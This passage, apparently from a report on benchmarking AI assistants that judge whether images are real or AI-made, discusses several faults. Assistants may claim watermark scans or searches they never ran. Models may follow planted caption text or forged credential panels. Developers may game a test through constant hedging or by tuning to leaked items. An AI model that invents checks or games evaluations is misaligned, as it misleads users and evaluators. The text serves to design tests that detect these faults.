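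The medical models more often changed both verdicts. A label can justify a different conclusion without changing the texture of an X-ray, so a model that starts to report unnatural texture after reading the label is presenting one piece of evidence as two. A user who sees both will be too confident. The models wrote their visual verdicts after reading the label, so even an unchanged visual verdict wasn't fully independent of it.

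The experiment can't show how overconfident the final answers were, because a model that put the chance of an edit at 55% and one that put it at 99% would both have answered "fake". If the first model also stated its confidence, the user would know that the case was close.

### A remedy that discards true labels

Chiu and colleagues also tested a way to remove the label's influence. GPT-5 mini first flags any field in the record that could decide the verdict without the image. The procedure replaces that field with "Unknown" and asks the main model again. If the verdict changes, the label was responsible for the original one. The main model also judges the image without any record and rates its confidence. If the label was responsible and this confidence was below high, the procedure uses the verdict from the "Unknown" version. Otherwise, it uses the image-only verdict.

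On images where the Nano Banana label had misled MedGemma-27B, this restored the right answer at least 99% of the time, compared with 92% to 97% for looking at the image alone. On images where the "AI-preprocessed" label had misled Lingshu-7B, this did no better than looking at the image alone.

Chiu and colleagues tested the procedure only where the label had caused a mistake, so these results are less impressive than they look. The procedure always discards the flagged label, even when the label is true. If a well-made edit carried an accurate "Edited by Nano Banana" note, the procedure would discard the best evidence and rely on a model that usually can't detect the edit. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that it can remove correct signals. Using it on a trusted content credential would make the assistant ignore evidence it should defer to.

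### Why a signature changes the argument

Anyone who can edit a patient's record can type "Edited by Nano Banana" into it. In the hospital example, suppose someone who wants to discredit genuine scans adds the label to another 1,000 authentic images. Only 300 of the 1,310 labelled images, or 23%, would then be edited, so the label would no longer justify answering "fake".

To forge a trusted content credential, the same person would need the signing key of a company on the trust list. Copying a credential from another file wouldn't work, because the picture's hash wouldn't match the one in the credential. The signature makes the company answerable for the statements in the record and rules out the easiest forgery, but it doesn't prove that every statement is true.

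The motive for adding a label matters more when the label has no signature. Someone passing off an AI picture as real has no reason to label it as AI, so an AI label in the poster's own post is fairly believable. A forger would write "Source: Hospital", so that label deserves less trust unless the record came directly from the hospital.

An assistant can confuse a verified provenance signal with an unverified claim because its language model may receive both as text. A user can type "SynthID detected" in a caption, and a forger can draw a convincing credentials panel onto the picture. The assistant should treat such text as a valid signal only when its own checking tool returned it for that file, and otherwise as a claim that still needs checking.

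Chiu and colleagues used only plain-text labels, so the 61.1-point drop doesn't measure how far a model would follow a signed credential. None of the tests described above gave an assistant the same picture with a valid credential, an invalid one and none at all. The medical results suggest that a model that follows an unsigned note almost every time might also follow the text of an invalid credential, even after the checker has reported that the record is unreliable.

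## How to design a test that catches overconfident verdicts

The published evidence has other gaps besides the lack of a credentials test. Most existing tests were designed to measure something other than confidence, so an overconfident assistant can do well on them.

| Design | Published example | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Only fakes | Chomnalez and Marchl's Sora videos | An assistant that calls everything fake scores 100% |
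| Only real pictures | The Tow Center's press photographs | An assistant that calls everything real scores 100% on authenticity |
| Forced choice of "real" or "AI" | Kim and colleagues' portraits | Guesses look like knowledge |
| Abstentions count as failures | The Sora videos again | A bluff costs no more than an honest "I can't tell" |
| One run per item | Tan and colleagues' evidence photographs | Answers that would change on a second try |
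| Unrealistic share of fakes | Salamon and colleagues' faces, seven-eighths of them fake | How often an "AI" verdict would be right in ordinary use |
| Bare model instead of the product | Full Fact's trial through developer interfaces | What the app's own tools and instructions change |

Forcing a choice between "real" and "fake" can easily hide what an assistant doesn't know. Suppose an assistant can correctly judge 70 pictures out of 100 and has no idea about the other 30. If it has to answer, it will guess about 15 of those correctly and score 85%. If it also states 85% confidence every time, its calibration error is zero, even though it was only guessing on 30 of the pictures.

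The way a test counts abstentions can reverse the trend it shows. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, a regular audit of how chatbots handle false news claims, sorts answers into debunks, misinformation and non-responses such as "I do not have enough context to make a judgment". According to The Decoder, ten chatbots' non-responses fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, while false answers rose from 18% to 35%. Debunks must therefore have risen from 51% to 65%. If NewsGuard had counted non-responses as failures, as in the Sora test, the failure rate would have fallen from 49% to 35%, and the chatbots would have seemed to improve. NewsGuard (2025) instead reported that the rate of false claims had almost doubled. Both descriptions are accurate, and readers need the rates for all three categories to choose between them.

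A single run can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol led the portrait test with 92.8%, but when Kim and colleagues ran it five more times with different labelled examples, one run scored only 84.5%, about the same as the best June models.

### Start with unpublished photographs

A better test could begin with 300 unpublished photographs. Suppose one shows a fallen tree across Mill Lane on 3 May. The testers keep the original, have an AI generator make a version of the same scene, and have an AI editor add a crushed car to a copy of the original. They also reuse the original photograph with a false caption.

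| File and caption | AI-generated? | Altered? | Shows what the caption claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photo, "Mill Lane, 3 May" | No | No | Yes |
| Real photo, "Cork, this morning" | No | No | No |
| Copy with added car, "Tree crushes car on Mill Lane" | In part | Yes | No |
| Generated picture, "Mill Lane, 3 May" | Yes | Not applicable | No |

Matching the files this way stops an assistant from scoring well by learning that, say, car crashes are usually fake and kitchens usually real. Graders mark each question separately. When there is a caption, the main score should depend on whether the assistant correctly judges if the picture shows what the caption claims, since a false caption would mislead the user. An assistant that answers "yes, it's real" to the Cork caption gets credit for noticing that nobody generated or edited the photo, but its main verdict is wrong.

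Testers also need a fixed rule for choosing among the generator's attempts. Chiu and colleagues accepted an edited medical image only if Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it realistic and detected the target diagnosis, and they allowed up to five rounds of revision. They then tested the same model on the images it had already rated realistic. Taking the first usable picture, as Tan and colleagues did, avoids this problem and is closer to what an ordinary, impatient forger would do.

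At least some of the generators should be newer than the assistants, and some should add no watermark. Otherwise the test could end up measuring only how well an assistant recognises older fakes, or watermarked ones such as Google's, and not those a user is likely to worry about.

Web search can't find unpublished photographs, so they can show whether an assistant treats a failed search as proof of fakery. The test also needs a second pool of published agency photographs to check whether the assistant can find an original.

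### Copies, captions and credentials

Each file then needs several versions:

1. the full-size file with a valid credential
2. the same file with an invalid credential
3. the same file with no credential
4. a screenshot of the picture after it has gone through a messaging app
5. a thumbnail

A tester can invalidate a credential by changing one pixel after signing. The picture looks the same, but its hash no longer matches. To remove a credential, the tester deletes the record and leaves the pixels alone. Chomnalez and Marchl had to use a free tool, EZremove.ai, to take Sora's moving logo off their videos. Such a tool may leave traces that change the assistant's answer separately from the logo's removal.

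Testers can show the assistant three versions of the same file, one with a valid credential, one with an invalid credential and one with none. An assistant that can read credentials should become more confident when a valid one supports its verdict, and should treat the other two versions almost alike. An assistant that can't read credentials should give about the same answer for all three. If it claims to have read one, it has made up the check.

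Real degraded copies are preferable to simulated ones. Ferdous degraded photographs with software, which allows precise steps (JPEG quality of 30, 15 and 7, for example), but acknowledges that nobody took those photographs under the conditions the software imitates. A messaging app may resize, sharpen and compress a picture all at once. Testers could use software for a few controlled steps and actual apps for the rest.

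Each caption is neutral, true or false. A neutral one might be "a friend sent me this". A true one gives the right place and date or says that AI made the picture, and a false one makes a plausible but wrong claim. This part of the test follows Chiu and colleagues, who kept the image fixed and changed only a "Source" field, so any consistent change in the verdicts had to come from the text.

Their labels carried no information, but in ordinary use most captions may well be true. The testers can compare matched pairs to measure how much captions sway the assistant. When they calculate calibration, they can then give true captions more weight than false ones, perhaps four to one.

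### Ask as a user would

Chomnalez and Marchl asked "is this real" because that is the wording people most often use with Grok. A new test should draw its wordings from real requests and assign them at random. The prompts should not begin with an instruction such as "you are a forensic expert", which few users would type.

Testers should ask "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" in a second message, after the assistant has answered, so that the question doesn't affect the answer. When Madhusudhan and colleagues used a prompt that also asked for a confidence rating, Claude Sonnet 4.5's abstention rate on unanswerable science questions rose from 1.2% to 26.6%, and GPT-5's from 4.9% to 39.0%. A test that asks for a rating in the first message may therefore measure a more cautious assistant than the one people use.

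Testers should put these questions to the consumer app, in a new chat each time. Full Fact used developer interfaces partly because it couldn't tell which model versions people were getting in the apps. This is a problem because a company can change the model behind an app halfway through a test. Running a small set of the same items through the developer interface every day would help show when this happens, and how much the app's answers differ from those the model gives outside the app.

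For every answer, the testers record:

- the full wording, with the date, device and any model name the app displays
- any percentage, and whether the assistant gave it unprompted
- any links, and whether the linked page contains the picture
- tool calls, from the log where there is one and otherwise from a screen recording
- errors, blank replies and answers that stop halfway

A test should count invalid outputs separately from wrong verdicts, because a user would find an unreadable reply useless but wouldn't be misled by it. Chiu and colleagues counted invalid outputs as wrong verdicts, and in the portrait test 21 of Kimi K3's responses were unreadable because they hit a length limit.

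Some items need repeat runs, preferably on different days, because the models in Kim and colleagues' test changed their answers on about a quarter of the portraits. If an assistant labels the same file "real, 95%" on Monday and "AI, 95%" on Tuesday, at least one of those figures is far too high, so testers can detect overconfidence without knowing the right answer.

### Questions that the evidence cannot settle

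"Cannot tell" means that the evidence available to the assistant fits "real" and "fake" about equally well, even though the testers know where every picture came from. The testers have to establish which items meet this definition before any assistant sees them, or they could excuse wrong answers and mark down lucky ones.

Testers can include questions that the assistant has no way to answer, so that any confident verdict is overconfident. For example, if they remove the metadata from an unpublished photo of a bare kitchen table and ask whether it was taken in March or April, nothing in the file or online will help.

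For generated pictures, test designers have to measure how much usable evidence the images contain. They could take 100 real photographs and 100 generated versions of the same scenes, reduce them all to thumbnails, and have forensic examiners and the best available detectors judge them. If 400 judgments, two per thumbnail, are right about 50% of the time, with a margin of 5 points, the thumbnails contain little evidence that anyone knows how to use. The designers should rely on the score for the whole pool rather than pick out the thumbnails that examiners got wrong, because with so few judgments of each one, most of those errors would be bad luck.

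Madhusudhan and colleagues used a similar procedure to check their unanswerable questions, which they had made from answerable ones in 22 ways, such as masking the relevant part of a page. Two models tried each question. The researchers rejected a question if both models could justify an answer, accepted it if both found it unanswerable, and reviewed it by hand if the models disagreed. This removed 12% of the image questions and 17% of the document questions. Three people also checked a sample of 200 from each set. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that the two models came from the same family as models in the test. This would be a serious problem for an authenticity test, because an item would count as undecidable when one model couldn't decide it, and related models would then score well for failing in the same way.

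The pool of 200 thumbnails exposes overconfidence even if someone disputes the label "cannot tell". Half the pictures are real, so an assistant that gives a verdict on all of them at 95% confidence will probably be right on about 100. If it is right on 130, more than luck would plausibly explain, it has found a clue the examiners missed, and the testers should drop the label in the next edition.

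The test should also include decidable items that resemble the undecidable ones. If every thumbnail is undecidable, a developer can teach an assistant to abstain whenever a file is small. Some thumbnails should therefore contain an obvious mistake, such as gibberish on a road sign, and some full-size pictures should be impossible to judge.

Before the first run, the testers can publish a hash of the complete answer key. The hash doesn't reveal the answers, but anyone can later use it to confirm that nobody changed the key after seeing the results.

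### Scoring the answers

The main score should be a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. If an answer gives no percentage, testers assign one using human ratings of its wording, fixed before the test. If an assistant writes "definitely real" and then says 70% when asked, testers score the wording and the number separately, because most users will see only the wording.

An abstention leaves the user with whatever they believed before, so the simplest way to score it is as a forecast equal to the base rate, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 when half the pictures are fake. Graders have to read the answers to recognise abstentions. Madhusudhan and colleagues searched for set phrases, which works when the prompt specifies what to write, but a phrase search would wrongly count an app's reply of "I can't tell for certain, but this is almost surely AI" as an abstention.

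Testers should report false alarms and misses separately, and break misses down into generated, altered and miscaptioned items. They should also plot accuracy against coverage, the share of items on which they accept the assistant's verdict. To do this, they sort the verdicts by stated confidence, take the most confident 20%, 40% and so on, and calculate the share of each group that is right. If the stated confidence is informative, accuracy will be highest at low coverage.

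To see how the results would look with a different share of fakes, the testers reweight them. If a share s of the test pictures are fake and the share to imitate is π, then

weight of each fake = π / s

weight of each real picture = (1 − π) / (1 − s)

Reasonable choices for π are 5%, 25% and 50%. About 25% of what Full Fact checks is AI-generated, but fact-checkers choose suspicious material, so the share may be lower for a typical user.

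Testers should penalize an assistant for reporting a check it didn't run, even when its verdict is right, because a false report of a watermark scan makes a guess look like a measurement. They could add 0.25 to the Brier score of any such answer. A fixed penalty doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so an assistant still gets its best score by stating its true confidence. The penalty should apply only when the record shows that the check didn't happen, for example when the assistant claims a search that isn't in the log or describes metadata in a file that has none. If an app hides its tool calls, testers won't be able to confirm many of the claims, and they should report how many.

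### How many answers are enough

Suppose an assistant says 95% and is really right 85% of the time. To measure a success rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For p = 0.85 and m = 0.05, this gives 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025, or about 196 answers. The interval would then be roughly 80% to 90%, which excludes 95%. The margin is 7 points with 100 answers, the number Ferdous had in each condition, and 11 points with 40. A margin of 3 points requires about 545 answers.

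If an assistant reports 95% confidence on three-fifths of the pictures, a tester needs about 327 pictures to collect 196 answers at that level, and roughly twice as many to check "AI" and "real" verdicts separately.

They also have to be answers about different pictures. Five runs on each of 40 pictures produce 200 answers, but the repeats mostly agree. If the correlation between them is 0.8, the number of independent answers they are worth is

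200 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 48

and the margin is 10 points instead of 5. Repeat runs show how stable an assistant is, but they are a poor substitute for more pictures. The different versions of one scene are related too, so the testers should calculate their margins by scene. Kim and colleagues did something similar when they grouped the portraits by face.

The test also needs enough real photographs to measure rare false alarms. To show that an assistant flags fewer than 1% of them, a tester needs it to judge about 300 without a false alarm. If the true rate were 1%, that would happen only about 5% of the time.

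### Two imaginary assistants

Suppose two assistants, D and E, judge 500 real pictures and 500 fakes, and 100 of each are undecidable. These figures are invented.

D gives a verdict on every picture, always at 95% confidence. It makes 40 false alarms and 20 misses on the 800 decidable pictures. It guesses on the rest and gets half of them right.

Assistant E abstains on the 200 undecidable pictures. It gives 95% confidence on 600 others, with 6 false alarms and 24 misses. It gives 70% confidence on the last 200, with 20 false alarms and 40 misses. An assistant that always abstains serves as a baseline.

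| | D | E | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all 1,000 | 84% | 71% | 0% |
| Right if it has to guess instead of abstaining | 84% | 81% | 50% |
| Real pictures called fake | 18% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Fakes called real | 14% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Right among its 600 most confident verdicts | 84% | 95% | None given |
| Brier score, 50% fake | 0.147 | 0.121 | 0.250 |
| Brier score, 25% fake | 0.156 | 0.096 | 0.188 |
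| Brier score, 5% fake | 0.163 | 0.058 | 0.048 |

D is more accurate than E, and would still be more accurate if the tester forced E to guess. But E has the better (lower) Brier score at every base rate. D's confidence is 11 points too high, and because it is the same for every picture, it doesn't help a user find the 160 mistakes. E's user can rely on the verdicts given with 95% confidence, at least when half the pictures are fake, and double-check the rest.

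Suppose that in 50 answers D also claimed to have run a search or scan that it hadn't, and that E did so in 4. The penalties add 0.0125 to D's score and 0.001 to E's, which widens the gap a little. The testers should also publish the counts, because a change of about 0.01 in the score understates how much 50 invented checks in 1,000 answers would matter to users.

In the bottom row, where only one picture in twenty is fake, the assistant that never gives a verdict gets the best Brier score, because D and E answer as if half of all pictures were fake. Only 20% of D's "fake" verdicts are right, and even E's "fake" verdicts at 95% confidence are right only 71% of the time. A balanced test would have missed this fault in E. To find out whether an assistant can adjust, the testers could vary the story around the picture, with "my sister sent this from her holiday" in some questions and "this is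 all over X" in others, and see whether its confidence changes sensibly.

### Constant hedging

The same row shows that if the headline figure were the Brier score at 5%, a company could game the test and beat E by having its assistant always answer "I can't tell." This strategy does badly when half the pictures are fake, so the ranking should use the balanced score, with the others printed beside it.

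Madhusudhan and colleagues included assistants that always, never or randomly abstain among their baselines, and every authenticity test should do the same. Their results also show how much accuracy can fall when an assistant is made more cautious. When they gave Sonnet 4.5 a second agent that could replace its answer with "I don't know", abstentions on the unanswerable science questions rose from 1.2% to 82.9%, but accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 60.7% to 38.2%. No system they tested exceeded 65% on both kinds of question.

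An assistant can hedge more subtly by giving a verdict on every picture with 60% confidence. If it is right 60% of the time, it has no calibration error, but its Brier score on a balanced set is 0.24, barely better than if it always abstained. Hedging only on the items in a known test is harder to catch, and the best defence is to keep the items secret.

### Leaks

Testing an app means uploading the pictures to the company that makes it, so a tester has to assume that any picture used once could turn up in later training data. Chiu and colleagues included a private set of children's X-rays because models might have seen the public ones, but a set that is private for the first round of testing may not be for the second.

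Testers can keep most of their photographs unpublished, use a fresh batch for each test, and publish the old batch with its answers. They can also include a few old photographs in each new test. If an assistant scores much better on those than on fresh ones of similar difficulty, it has probably seen them before. Publishing the answers affects web search even sooner than training, because the answer key can appear in search results within days. For pictures already in circulation, Full Fact's practice of asking assistants just before publishing a fact-check, and again afterwards, is therefore worth copying.

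### What it would cost

With 300 scenes there are 900 files. Five versions of each file with three captions make 13,500 combinations, and asking about each one five times in each of two wordings would take 135,000 answers per assistant. A much smaller sample is enough. Giving each file two combinations at random takes 1,800 answers. Repeating 360 of those four more times adds 1,440, and 200 undecidable thumbnails bring the total to 3,440. Each of the five versions still gets 360 first answers, and each caption gets 600.

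The model fees are modest. Kim and colleagues give Claude Fable 5's list price as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. At that price, a 5,000-token picture and question with a 300-token answer would cost 6.5 cents, and 3,440 of them would cost about $220, not counting any searches or hidden reasoning.

Human grading costs more, because two graders spending two minutes each on every answer would need a combined 230 hours or so per assistant. A language model could grade the answers first, with people checking a random sample and every apparent abstention or invented check. Usage limits also slow testing in the apps. Gemini allows each account about ten image checks a day, so if every question triggered a check, ten accounts would need about five weeks, and the app could easily change in that time.

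A smaller group could drop the captions and credentials and still learn a lot. A test of four hundred pictures, half of them fake, would be enough to expose an assistant like D if it had to state its confidence for each picture and was allowed to abstain.

### Full Fact's benchmark

The closest thing to a continuing public test is a benchmark planned by Full Fact. After its trial, Full Fact argued that no independent body systematically checks whether AI services are accurate, consistent and open about their limits. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a public, auditable benchmark that puts the same questions to leading models every day and marks the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether a model communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limitations.

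Full Fact published the first results, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in mid-October 2026. Staff marked ten weeks of daily answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some models presented old information as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. One stopped giving a coherent answer. Full Fact plans to publish further reports over the next year.

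The first phase appears to include no pictures or videos, so it can't yet show how well assistants judge them. Repeating the questions daily would suit an authenticity test, since it can catch answers that change from one day to the next. But 22 questions are far too few to measure calibration. Ten weeks would produce up to 1,540 answers per model, but if a model gave the same answer to each question every day, they would provide no more information than 22 answers, and the margin of error on an 85% success rate would be about 15 percentage points.

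Full Fact also publishes its questions and model answers, which lets anyone check the marking. A developer could tune a model to them, but the benefit is limited because the right answers to questions about current policy change over time. The origin of a photograph never changes, so if Full Fact adds pictures, it will probably have to keep each batch private until testing with that batch ends.
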